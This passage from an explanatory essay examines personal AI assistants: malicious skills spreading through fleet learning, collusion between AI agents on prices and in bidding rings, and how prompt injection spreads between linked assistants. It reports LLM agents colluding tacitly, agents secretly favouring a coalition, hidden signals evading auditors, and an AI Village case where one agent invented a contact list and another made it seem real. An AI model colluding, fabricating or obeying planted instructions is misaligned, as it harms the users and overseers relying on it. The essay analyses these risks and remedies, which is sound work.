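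Screening has not solved the problem. *After the Party* (2026) compared three security scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. The most popular tenth of skills received almost half of all downloads, so an attacker who took over one of them could reach many users.

OpenClaw's users at least had to choose and install each skill. In a system such as SkillClaw, which sends new skills to every assistant each morning, a malicious skill that passed the nightly test would reach all users without any of them choosing to install it.

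A company that discovers a malicious skill can remove it from every assistant at once, through the same channel that spread it. Users of separate assistants would each have to hear about the problem and fix it themselves, and many never would. A company can also limit the damage by sending each update to 1% of its users first and keeping the previous version ready to restore. With a million users, a visible fault would then affect 10,000 people before the update reached anyone else.

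A hidden trigger would pass such a trial, because nothing goes wrong until someone uses it. Poison in a model's weights is harder to remove than a text file, since the company may have to return to an older model and lose whatever the newer one has learned since. A fix can't recover passwords a skill has already stolen or money an assistant has already spent.

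## Collusion between assistants

The 100 assistants that picked the same restaurant did so without any agreement, and they mostly hurt their own users. When assistants do coordinate, their users can gain while someone else loses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the usual definition of collusion, which is a coordinated departure from rules or norms that benefits the participants at others' expense.

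Much coordination is harmless. When six friends' assistants order one large car, the friends save money, and no rule entitles the taxi company to six fares. Similarly, if 20 neighbours' assistants ask an installer for a joint price on solar panels, the installer knows it is dealing with a group, saves on travel and can refuse. It would be different if the neighbours posed as rival bidders.

Legitimate cooperation is harder to distinguish from collusion when a group is so large that the other side has no one else to deal with. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, propose AI agents that negotiate licence fees for writers and artists, and list collusion among the ways such a market could fail. A few illustrators whose agents compare offers are only learning what a well-informed publisher already knows, but if every illustrator's agent holds out for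 the same fee, publishers face a cartel, even though each member is weak alone.

Users' assistants can collude against a seller or against buyers outside their group. Sellers' agents can work together to keep prices high for users. Assistants can also collude against the people they serve. For example, a buyer's and a seller's assistant from the same company might both recommend an expensive courier that pays the company a commission.

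### A bidding ring

Suppose Ruth's and Omar's assistants are bidding for the same second-hand guitar. It is worth $100 to Ruth and $80 to Omar, and the seller has set a minimum price, or reserve, of $20. This is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, or the reserve if that is higher. Ruth's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so her assistant does best to bid her full $100. Omar's assistant bids $80 for the same reason. Ruth wins, pays $80 and is $20 better off.

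If Omar's assistant agrees to stay out, Ruth pays only $20. The two assistants have saved $60, and if they split it evenly, Ruth sends Omar $30.

| | Competing | Colluding |
|---|---|---|
| Seller receives | $80 | $20 |
| Ruth gains | $20 | $50 |
| Omar gains | $0 | $30 |

Ruth gets the guitar either way, so the ring creates nothing of value. It just moves $60 from the seller to the two buyers.

Omar's assistant has no reason to break the agreement. If it bid $80, Ruth's assistant would win with its bid of $100, and Omar would lose his $30. To win, it would have to outbid her and pay $100 for a guitar worth $80 to him. The ring is much less stable if the winner pays their own bid. Ruth's assistant would then bid $20, and Omar's could take the guitar for $21, which gains him $59 instead of $30. Idowu and colleagues report that competition specialists often recommend auctions in which each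 bidder makes a single secret offer, because a cartel member can then cheat the others before they notice.

Rings have other weaknesses. If an outsider bids $50, Ruth has to pay $50, and the ring saves only half as much. The seller can also raise the reserve, though a reserve that is too high leaves the guitar unsold. And Ruth's assistant has to trust what Omar's assistant tells it. If Omar's assistant claims he would have bid $95, the apparent saving rises to $75 and his half to $37.50. A company that ran both assistants might already know what each user would pay.

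### How high prices can last without any message

Sellers' agents may be able to collude without communicating. Suppose two online shops let AI agents set their prices each day. If both agents keep prices high, each shop earns $10 a day. If one agent undercuts the other, its shop takes most of the customers and earns $18 that day. The other agent then permanently stops keeping its price high, and from the next day each shop earns the competitive profit of $4 a day.

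Whether undercutting pays depends on δ, the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. It is lower if an agent is impatient or if the two shops may not compete again. Keeping prices high is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). If π_C is the profit from colluding, π_D the profit from undercutting and π_N the competitive profit, high prices can last when

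δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/(π_D − π_N)

Here the right-hand side is (18 − 10)/(18 − 4), or about 0.57. Neither agent gains by undercutting if both value a dollar tomorrow at about 57 cents or more today.

This assumes that each agent always notices when the other undercuts it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, also work out the condition when an agent notices only with probability ρ:

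δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/(π_D − π_C + ρ(π_C − π_N))

With the same profits, the threshold rises to 0.73 if an agent notices half the time, and to 0.93 if it notices one time in ten. Hiding agents' prices from their rivals therefore makes collusion harder. Neither formula shows whether real agents would arrive at high prices in the first place.

### Experiments with pricing agents

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error how much each price tends to earn in each situation. As Idowu and colleagues recount, these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. The programs learned slowly. Keppo and colleagues, who trained similar programs, waited until the programs' choices had stayed the same for 100,000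 rounds.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer replaced these programs with language models in a 2024 study. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the models also reached high prices without any instruction to collude, and small changes in the prompt could substantially change those prices. Their written reasoning suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. When an agent did cut its price, the responses looked like punishment.

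Those studies mostly used identical or nearly identical agents. Keppo and colleagues tested whether high prices survive when the agents differ. Their sellers used a version of DeepSeek-R1, and each could see its own sales and profits and usually its rivals' past prices. Each unit cost $1 to supply. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47, and the price that would maximise their joint profit was $1.92. Patient agents were instructed to value future profit using a discount factor of δ = 0.95, while short-sighted agents considered only the current round. Each setup had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

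| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one larger model and one smaller | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

In the market with five sellers, prices never settled, so the table gives the average of the lowest final prices. Keppo and colleagues' demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers, and even the lowest prices were about 15% above that. The researchers conclude that collusion breaks down with five sellers, but they compare every market with the competitive price for two, so the table overstates how much adding competitors helped buyers.

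Prices were more extreme with GPT-5 mini, a newer model. Two patient agents charged an average of $2.31, 57% above the competitive price and well above the price that would have earned them the most. By the same demand formula, each seller earned only about 7% more than it would have by competing. Making the agents different lowered the average price to $2.00 (still 36% above the competitive price) when only one agent was patient, and to $2.09 (still 42% above) when only one could see its rival's prices.

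Researchers disagree about whether such prices show collusion or poor judgement. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) describes five simulated firms, all run by GPT-4, that chose how much to produce and invest. They made the most profitable investment in 99.8% of decisions but kept prices above the competitive level, which the paper interprets as intentional tacit collusion. However, the best investment was the same in every case, and an agent could find it without predicting what its four rivals would do. GPT-5 mini's prices also look more like a mistake than a clever strategy, since they barely raised profits. Keppo and colleagues leave the question open and argue that the prices matter more to buyers than the reasons for them.

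Collusion can take forms other than high prices for one product. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which simulated firms with a lasting memory divided several products among themselves, again without exchanging messages.

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) is the most relevant to fleet learning because it studies agents whose instructions evolved to increase profit. The improved instructions made prices more stable and still worked in markets the agents had not seen. They included advice such as keeping a steady discount to the rival's price. A company that improved its sellers' shared skills solely to raise profit might therefore spread collusive advice to all of them, even if nobody meant to write any.

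### Agents that favour each other over the task

There is less evidence that assistants collude against their own principals. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that were supposed to pursue one shared goal. The tasks were to divide up software work, transfer hospital patients and schedule meetings. In the main test, the researchers gave two agents in each team a private channel but did not tell them to favour each other.

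To detect collusion in what the agents did, the researchers measured regret, meaning how much more reward an agent could have earned by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. They then calculated

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the pair

If each member of the pair could have earned one more point and each of the others four more, the pair's advantage is three. A separate language model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

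The pair's advantage was higher than in teams without a private channel for 11 of the 19 models tested. The score for the messages rose by a point or more with only two models. Nakamura and colleagues see this as a sign of hidden collusion that reading the messages would miss. But if the channel made no difference, chance alone would raise the advantage with about half the models, so 11 out of 19 is weak evidence. The channel also let the pair talk more, which could have helped them do well even if they weren't trying to harm the others. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects.

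The agents could collude when told to. Instructions to put the pair's reward first increased the advantage with 15 of the 19 models. Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often acted normally. Colluding agents also got in each other's way when they all chose the same attractive task.

In another test, several agents repeated a false claim that a colleague was away all week. The more agents repeated it, the more widely the others believed it, though the quality of the schedule suffered less. If Ruth's colleagues wanted to keep Omar out of a meeting, their assistants could all tell hers that he was away. Her assistant could protect itself by checking with Omar's. In the experiments, checking claims and monitoring the private channel both reduced this kind of collusion.

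The measure is hard to use with personal assistants. Nakamura and colleagues could calculate the value of every possible action to every agent, but nobody can do that for how real people spend their evenings or what they buy. Their agents also shared one goal, whereas Ruth's assistant is supposed to favour Ruth. If she and Omar do better than their colleagues, it may only mean they have better assistants.

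### Why personal assistants differ from pricing agents

The pricing agents faced the same rivals for hundreds of rounds, but most of a personal assistant's work isn't like that. Omar is selling one bicycle and may never sell anything to Ruth again. If there is a 10% chance of another sale, δ can't be higher than 0.1, far below the 0.57 needed in the example of the two shops. A bidding ring doesn't depend on repeated dealings in the same way, because Ruth can pay Omar as soon as she has the guitar. It does need messages and a promise Omar can trust, and a good channel between assistants would supply both.

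Users are probably most exposed as customers. Shops compete with the same rivals every day and can see their prices, so the pricing experiments apply to them fairly directly. *Institutional AI* also describes work by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of users' shopping agents. Sellers could similarly exploit the tendency to accept the first offer, which appeared in Microsoft's simulated market. A user may then pay too much even though her assistant is loyal and no companies have agreed to collude.

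Fleet learning could bring back the repeated dealings that individual users lack. Ruth and Omar may never meet again, but copies of the same company's assistant deal with one another all the time. If the company trains them to get the best average result for all its users, hard bargaining between Ruth's and Omar's assistants doesn't help, because every dollar one user gains, the other loses. Paying an outside seller $20 for a guitar instead of $80 does raise the average. Training could therefore reward the assistants for forming a bidding ring that no user had asked for. None of the experiments described here tested this.

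### One company that advises everyone

In hub-and-spoke collusion, rivals coordinate through a common intermediary, the hub, instead of dealing with one another. A company that runs many people's assistants could become a hub even if the assistants never exchange a message. It may know the most Ruth would pay for a bicycle and the least Omar would accept. If it also advises ten other bicycle sellers, it could tell all of them to hold out for a higher price.

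The leading case concerns apartment rents. RealPage is the largest supplier in the United States of software that recommends rents to landlords, with at least 80% of that market by its own estimate. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and later added six property management companies as defendants. According to the complaint, which appears in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), landlords shared private data, including the rents tenants actually paid, discounts, applications and future vacancies. RealPage updated the data every night, pooled it and used it to recommend rents to the landlords' competitors.

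According to the complaint, landlords knew that the data they supplied would help set their rivals' rents, and they supplied it because they benefited from their rivals' data in return. RealPage told one landlord that competitors' data could show when to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10. The software also had "guardrails" that tended to push rents up, and many landlords set it to accept recommendations automatically. A RealPage executive said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press, so no court ruled on whether these allegations were true.

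The RealPage settlement is a useful model for fleet learning because it treats advice and training separately. Under the rules described in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's software may generally use only the landlord's own data and public information when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on competitors' private data if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a current lease. The existing models must not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data must not distinguish areas within the country at all.

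Applying these rules to assistants would prevent Omar's assistant from using Ruth's private limit while it bargains with her. It could still learn from last year's sales that bicycles like his tend to sell for about $150. The delay would make little sense for other lessons. A year-old procedure for an airline's rebooking page may no longer work, and sharing a current one doesn't help anyone fix prices. A company could delay sharing data about prices and contract terms but share its other lessons immediately.

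RealPage must also let landlords choose their own settings for automatically accepting recommendations, and any limit on rent cuts must apply equally to increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Users of a hub can be liable too. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, MLex reported in June (*LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

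Critics doubt that the settlement changes enough. The American Antitrust Institute, in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), asked the Justice Department how the settlement's terms would stop RealPage from coordinating the exchange of data and setting common pricing rules. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, told landlords they could carry on mostly as before. The underlying problem is that competitors who follow the same model may still respond to the market in the same way, even if the model never uses their current data.

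Keppo and colleagues see their results as support for limits on data, since prices fell when one seller could no longer see its rival's. The comparison is loose because only one seller lost access in their experiment, while the settlement restricts the data a shared adviser may use for every landlord. Landlords can also still see one another's advertised rents.

### California's law on common pricing algorithms

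California's *AB 325*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, could apply to more than rents. It prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract or conspiracy to restrain trade. The definition, quoted by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, covers any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2025), says this includes public data. The law also forbids coercing anyone into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends.

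Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith argue in *AB 325 and SB 763* that the ban on agreements covers the same conduct as before and that the main change is to make lawsuits easier to start. A plaintiff in California now needs to allege only facts that make an agreement plausible. In federal court, a plaintiff generally has to allege facts that rule out independent action (Morgan Lewis, 2025). Legislators first planned to prohibit pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' private data, but dropped that provision.

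An assistant that used everyone's sales to tell its users what to charge for their old bicycles might fit California's definition of a common pricing algorithm. A plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion. The Justice Department could point to landlords who allegedly knew how RealPage would use their data, but someone who installs an assistant to sell a bicycle may not know that it also advises other sellers. Such a law is even harder to apply to tacit collusion, because the agents haven't agreed to anything.

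### Remedies and their drawbacks

The most direct remedy is to separate the data of people on opposite sides of a deal. The company would store Ruth's and Omar's limits separately, and neither person's assistant could use the other person's limit. The same rule would apply to rival bidders and rival sellers. It would block some useful services, such as finding when two people are both free or planning an outing from six friends' tastes, unless users could make exceptions. Users would have to trust the company to follow the rule, or someone would have to check that it did.

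Audits could provide that check. Idowu and colleagues recommend keeping records of agents' messages, actions and use of memory, and inspecting some of them at random so agents can't predict when to behave well. An auditor could also replay a negotiation without the messages to see whether the agents still coordinated. For personal assistants, those records are people's private conversations, so auditing them creates a new privacy risk. Agents may also hide signals in ordinary-looking text, which an auditor could easily miss.

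Auditors also need to know what honest competition would look like. Two copies of one model may name the same price only because they reason alike, and Idowu and colleagues warn that monitoring can mistake this similarity for coordination. A rule strict enough to catch every colluding group might also penalise neighbours who openly buy solar panels together.

Using different models on each side might make coordination harder, but the evidence is limited. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, a language model paired with a Q-learning program never settled on a stable high price, and prices ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level, but nobody would use a Q-learning program as a personal assistant. Pairing a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one slowed the agents down but didn't lower the final price much, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one. The tests didn't pair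 language models from different companies, which is the kind of pairing users could choose.

A simple instruction not to collude had a much larger effect. When Keppo and colleagues added one to GPT-5 mini's prompt, the average price with two patient agents fell from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above the cost of $1. That is far below the competitive price, so an assistant with this instruction might sell its user's belongings too cheaply. Keppo and colleagues also note that companies may have little reason to add the instruction and that regulators would find it hard to verify.

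Idowu and colleagues survey measures used against human cartels and suggest equivalents for AI agents, but don't test them. One is to penalise agents that collude. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues, a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average almost eliminated collusion between Q-learning programs. Such a penalty would also penalise a seller that charged more because its product was better. Other penalties restrict an agent's tools or ban it from a marketplace, but a company could make a small change to a banned agent and release it under a new name. A ban would also punish users who had no part in the collusion.

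The first cartel member to report the others can often escape a fine. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. A marketplace could similarly reward the first assistant to report a bidding ring. Omar's assistant would then have a reason to report Ruth's if the reward was more than his $30 share. But agents might invent accusations against competitors, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. Reporting also does little against tacit collusion, because an agent may have learned to keep prices high without anything in its reasoning that it could recognise as a conspiracy.

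Banerjee's proposal, which Idowu and colleagues also describe, does not require a confession. A marketplace would promise to compensate the first seller to cut its price for revenue it loses if the others cut theirs to punish it. In the example of the two shops, the shop could undercut its rival without losing future profits, so its agent would have no reason to wait. In theory the marketplace never has to pay, because every seller cuts its price at once. But it would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, and agents might learn to stage a price war to collect the money.

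Marketplaces can also change their rules to make collusion less profitable. They could make the winner of an auction pay their own bid, hide bidders' identities or delay the publication of prices. These changes don't require anyone to read private messages or guess what an agent intended. But they can also make honest cooperation harder, and hiding prices from rival sellers may hide them from buyers' assistants. Idowu and colleagues therefore suggest trying new systems in simulations and small pilots first, with the power to suspend agents if something goes wrong. They also recommend that the team that works on improving the agents' results should not decide what counts as collusion.

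## Why most assistants still serve one user in isolation

Few personal assistants have a dedicated way to deal with someone else's assistant, so bidding rings between them are still hypothetical. Among the main products, only Instinct is known to link its users' assistants directly. Companies have made more progress with fleet learning, where assistants learn from many users, as Muse's shared lessons and Instinct's training terms show.

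### How the main products are set up

According to Meta (2026), each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, which stores her data and the logins for any service she connects, and no one else's agent can reach it. A second agent on the same machine, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does on the internet. Muse can negotiate with outsiders, some of whom may have their own assistants, but Meta's launch announcement describes no channel from one Muse to another.

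OpenAI's dots arrived three weeks later, on 29 September. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that users would soon be able to control several of them. That would give each user more agents without connecting her to anyone else's. Another OpenAI product, ChatGPT Work, already gave each user an 8 GB cloud server, as Muse does, though Reece thinks hardly anyone knew (*Muse’s mission*, 2026).

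OpenClaw and Hermes run on the user's own hardware or on a cheap rented server. MK describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru, Danny John Kurian, who is building an OpenClaw setup with several modules that all serve him. One tracks the expiry dates of his groceries, another summarises his email and a third vacuums chosen rooms of his home. An owner can connect an OpenClaw agent to a chat service where other people's agents are present, as *Agents of Chaos* did with Discord, but then has to decide what the agent may tell them.

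Instinct, the one exception, is invite-only, according to Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, which limits how many people can try its network.

| Assistant | Where it runs | Who holds the user's data | How it can deal with another user's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | A separate virtual machine for each user | Meta | Ordinary messages, or an outside service such as TalkTo |
| OpenClaw, Hermes | The user's hardware or a rented server | The user, apart from text sent to an outside model | Any chat service the user connects |
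| Instinct | A cloud computer for each assistant | Instinct | A built-in network of trusted users |

The table leaves out dots, Google's Gemini Spark and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, because it is harder to establish where they keep data and whether they can reach other users' assistants.

Assistants at work have more contact with each other, though mostly by accident. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues asked online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups how they use agents. Many had several agents but rarely designed them to coordinate. Two employees' assistants might still affect each other by editing the same document or calendar. The consultation covered only a selection of firms, but it suggests that the 150 organisations backing the A2A protocol are well ahead of ordinary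 practice.

Even when companies use agents to negotiate with other companies, the other side is often a person. Reid and colleagues give the example of Walmart, which uses agents from the firm Pactum to bargain with human suppliers. Freight companies similarly use agents to agree rates with carriers, most of whom are still human. Customers have begun to send their own agents to services that companies built for people, so some firms are dealing with customers' assistants without having planned to.

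### Models trained to serve one user

A model trained on conversations with one user at a time can safely repeat anything that user has told it, so it gets little practice at tracking who told it each fact and who else may know it. Reid and colleagues call this "single-user training" and identify it as a cause of leaks when an agent deals with several people. They cite a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks that involved summarising a meeting of several people, even when given explicit instructions about privacy. Other work they cite found that models became worse at withholding information as conversations grew longer.

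Giving Ruth and Omar separate assistants avoids part of this problem, because neither model has both people's private data in its input. But a linked assistant still learns private things about other people. If Omar's assistant explains that he can't meet on Tuesday because of a job interview, Ruth's assistant must then keep the interview from their manager's assistant. An isolated assistant can also learn about the interview, from an email Omar sends Ruth, but it has far fewer chances to pass it on.

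Software outside the model can do some of the work of keeping private data from the wrong people. In one method that Reid and colleagues describe, the model receives placeholders, such as "address_1", instead of real data. When the model writes a message containing a placeholder, a separate program checks whether the recipient may have the address before filling it in. In another method, the model writes a short program to process the data, and the software that runs this program tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks it from going to the wrong person. Like the firewalls described earlier, both methods work better for bookings than for chats between friends.

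Single-user training also makes models too ready to obey. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has permission to do something and is tricked into doing it for someone who doesn't have that permission. For example, Omar's assistant can't open Ruth's work files, but it can ask Ruth's assistant to open one and summarise it. Reid and colleagues explain that models generally don't learn to question the authority behind a request. They propose that the harness check permission again at every sensitive action and never treat another agent's message as proof that the principal agreed.

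Developers could fix much of this by training models on conversations among several people who are allowed to know different things. Language models don't have to be trained for a single user, and companies have a reason to change this because workplace assistants already need to serve whole teams.

Testing will remain difficult for longer. If ten assistants are on the market, testing each one alone takes ten sets of trials. Testing every pairing takes 55, counting two copies of the same product, and testing every line-up for a group of six friends takes 5,005. An update to any one product changes 2,002 of those line-ups. Each line-up also needs repeated trials, because the same agents can behave differently from the same starting conditions. A company can't inspect a rival's assistant, so it has to test against whatever version the rival lets it use.

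Testers have to check assistants together, because agents that work well separately can fail as a group. Reid and colleagues recount a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a name that made the list seem real. The agents spent four days searching for the contents, although people repeatedly told them the list didn't exist. None of the agents was hostile, and all were working towards the same goal.

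### How isolation limits an attack

An attack that takes over an isolated assistant usually harms one user. If assistants are linked, the harm depends on how many others each one contacts and how readily they obey. Let k be the number of assistants that each one regularly messages, and p the probability that a recipient follows a planted instruction and passes it on. Each compromised assistant then compromises, on average,

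R = k × p

others. If R is below 1, the attack dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) assistants in total. If R is above 1, it can keep growing until it runs out of new targets.

The models in Liu's negotiation tests followed planted instructions in 5% to 57% of cases. Suppose each assistant has ten contacts, and R is the average number of them it passes an attack on to. At the lowest rate, R is 0.5, and an attack reaches two assistants on average. At the highest, R is 5.7, and the third round alone could reach about 185. These figures are pessimistic, because a model that follows an instruction won't necessarily pass it on, and friends' contacts overlap. But they show why a company that can't yet get its models to ignore nearly all planted instructions would prefer to keep its assistants from contacting one another.

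Instinct keeps k small by having users link only to people they fully trust. This helps less than it seems to, since a trusted friend's assistant may be following instructions in a stranger's email. A company can also reduce p with the fixed forms described earlier. As models improve, companies should be able to allow more links safely, so security is more a reason to start with few links than to avoid linking assistants altogether.

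Isolation is also easy to explain and check. If no other user's agent may connect to a machine, there are no exceptions for software to misjudge. Letting friends' agents connect only for suitable purposes would require somebody to define "suitable", and better models won't remove that need.

Keeping users' data separate from one another doesn't protect it from the company that runs the assistants. Meta promises to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems, but *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this is a policy and not a property of the system. Only the encrypted version, which Meta itself can't read, would make it more than a policy. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* adds that nobody outside Meta could check whether Meta is really unable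 to read that version until the company published the details.

### Who answers for a bad deal

Ruth might need a bicycle for a race on Saturday. Her assistant offers Omar's assistant $150 for his bicycle, with "delivery Friday", and Omar's assistant accepts, interpreting the phrase as the day he would ship the bicycle rather than the day it would arrive. Ruth misses the race. She may blame Omar, the supplier of either assistant, or herself for letting an assistant make the deal.

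Reid and colleagues give three reasons why such a failure can be hard to trace. The records may be incomplete, they may be complete but not show which step mattered, or there may be no single faulty step. The third reason applies to Ruth's case, since each assistant acted sensibly on its own reading of the phrase. Better record-keeping would solve the first problem and help with the second, but it wouldn't solve the third, so somebody has to decide beforehand how to share the loss when no single step is at fault.

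Companies that connect their agents can agree by contract on what each term means, how to settle disputes and who pays for which mistakes. Two friends with assistants from different suppliers have no such agreement, and neither friend can reverse a deal the assistants have made without the other's consent. The assistants can also send thousands of messages in the time it takes one person to write a complaint. Punishing the other friend's assistant would do little good, because it has no money or job to lose.

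Ordinary shopping already has a partial solution. Muse can pay through Link, Stripe's payment service. According to Meta, Link covers damaged or lost items and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. A company could offer similar protection for deals between assistants. If one sale in 200 ended in a loss of $150, cover would cost 75 cents per sale, before administration and fraud. Zuckerberg wants Meta to earn a small cut of Muse's transactions, which could pay for this cover.

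Insurance and standard contracts could remove the problem for small sales within a few years, since money can replace a bicycle. But they could leave it in place for private information. If a woman's assistant tells her colleague that she is pregnant, nobody can undo the disclosure, and money does little to help her.

### A network needs friends on it

A channel between assistants is of little use to its first users. If Ruth regularly makes plans with 20 people, and one person in ten uses her brand of assistant, she can expect to reach two of them through it. If people chose independently, the chance that five particular friends all use it would be one in 100,000. But friends usually copy and invite each other, which is why Instinct's group of six could exist. Invitations may even help by bringing in people who already know one another.

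Even a popular assistant can have too few users for most of them to know another user. Meta's Muse passed 2.8 million downloads and reached about 640,000 daily users in its first 12 days, according to *扎克伯格：Muse真正的想象空间，是让Agent互相交流*, a short piece from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. At launch it was available only to adults in the United States, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Its daily users were therefore about one in 400 American adults. If they were spread evenly, only about one in 20 of them would have had another daily user among 20 acquaintances.

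Connecting rival products would help users much sooner. If half of all people had some assistant and every assistant could reach every other, Ruth could expect to reach ten of her 20 contacts. The chance that all five friends could connect through their assistants would rise to one in 32.

The largest supplier of assistants would gain least from connecting its network to others. Suppose one company serves 40% of people and another serves 10%. While their networks are separate, a user with 20 contacts can reach eight through the large company but only two through the small one, which is a good reason to choose the large one. If the companies connect their networks, users of either can reach ten. The large company's users gain two contacts and the small one's gain eight, but the large company loses its main advantage over its rival. It may therefore refuse to connect even though every user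 would benefit.

A dispute between Meta and Amazon shows how a large company may respond to another's assistant. Heer (2026), in *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’*, notes that buying groceries on Amazon through Muse appears to violate Amazon's terms of service. Azhar argues that a successful assistant would stand between its users and everything they buy, so Amazon has more at stake than server traffic. This is only indirect evidence, because the case involves a shop rather than a rival assistant. But OpenAI or Google could have the same worry about letting Muse become the place where their users make plans.

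Email and text messages further weaken the case for a new channel, since they already reach everyone and no company can easily withdraw them. A dedicated channel has to improve on them enough to make people switch. It probably doesn't for moving one meeting, but it might for arranging a weekly outing with six people.

The small number of users is a temporary obstacle that could disappear quickly if Muse or Siri reached most phone owners. Large companies' reason to keep their assistants closed is structural and gets stronger as the companies grow. A widely used open standard or a legal duty to connect with other assistants could overcome it. So could open-source assistants, whose developers don't depend on keeping users in one network.

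The cost of computing no longer seems to be much of an obstacle. Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* reports that Muse came with up to 100 million free tokens a week. If two assistants each used 100,000 tokens to agree on a plan, a user could make up to a thousand plans a week without paying.

### Users who are wary

People have been quick to try personal assistants, but trying one takes less trust than giving it access to everything. Azhar reports that Muse became the top free iPhone app in the United States soon after its launch. After the keyboard sale, Matt Robb cut Muse off from most of his apps. An assistant that can't read its user's calendar can't tell a friend's assistant when the user is free.

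Companies have also given users reasons to doubt how assistants handle their requests. Contractors quietly placed some of the phone calls that users asked Meta's Muse agent to make, according to internal posts seen by Reuters and described in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some Meta staff raised privacy concerns. A user who thinks she is giving private details to software may feel differently if a stranger reads them out over the phone.

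Two assistants can link only if both users trust the arrangement. If 30% of users would let their assistant answer other people's assistants, and they chose independently, only about 9% of pairs could link. Each user also has to trust the other's provider with whatever their own assistant shares, though they never chose that provider or agreed to its terms.

Other people see little for an assistant to do. Heer went through his own to-do list and found plants to water, a house to clean and things to repair, very few of which software could handle. Connecting assistants to one another wouldn't help with those chores. It would be most useful to people who spend much of their time arranging things with others, such as parents sharing school runs or managers with full calendars.

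Organisations have a more formal reason for caution, since they usually have to assess the risks of a new system before using it. Reid and colleagues found that many agents never get past experiments because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't list in advance. Consumers can connect an OpenClaw agent to their bank accounts without any such assessment, whether they have accepted the risk or haven't thought about it. Linked assistants may therefore spread first among enthusiastic individuals, who have the least protection if something goes wrong.

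Trust could grow quickly if assistants behaved well for a few years, as it did with online payments. But one widely reported leak between friends' assistants could put off even people whose own assistants had never made a mistake.

### The argument for an assistant modelled on one person

The writer Gwern Branwen argues on principle for tying an assistant to one person, whereas isolation has so far looked like a temporary state that companies would leave if they could. His essay *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025, revised June 2026) proposes that each person have a "guardian angel", a model trained to emulate that person's personality, values and preferences. The user would decide what is worth doing, somewhat like the head of a company, and copies of the model would work out how to do it.

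Gwern's argument starts from the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you would want. Contracts, supervision and rewards are the usual remedies. Gwern would instead make the agent as similar to its principal as possible, so that their aims differ less. He says this solves the problem only "weakly" and can't solve the larger problems of AI alignment.

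The same similarity is supposed to make the angel secure. An ordinary assistant is built to help whoever is writing, so an attacker only has to sound like a user. A guardian angel would have one user built in, "for whom following a prompt attack would be absurd". If a web page told Ruth's angel to send her passport to a stranger, the request would make as little sense to the angel as to Ruth. Because it would have only one user, it couldn't confuse one principal's permissions with another's. It would also screen her incoming messages for scams and propaganda.

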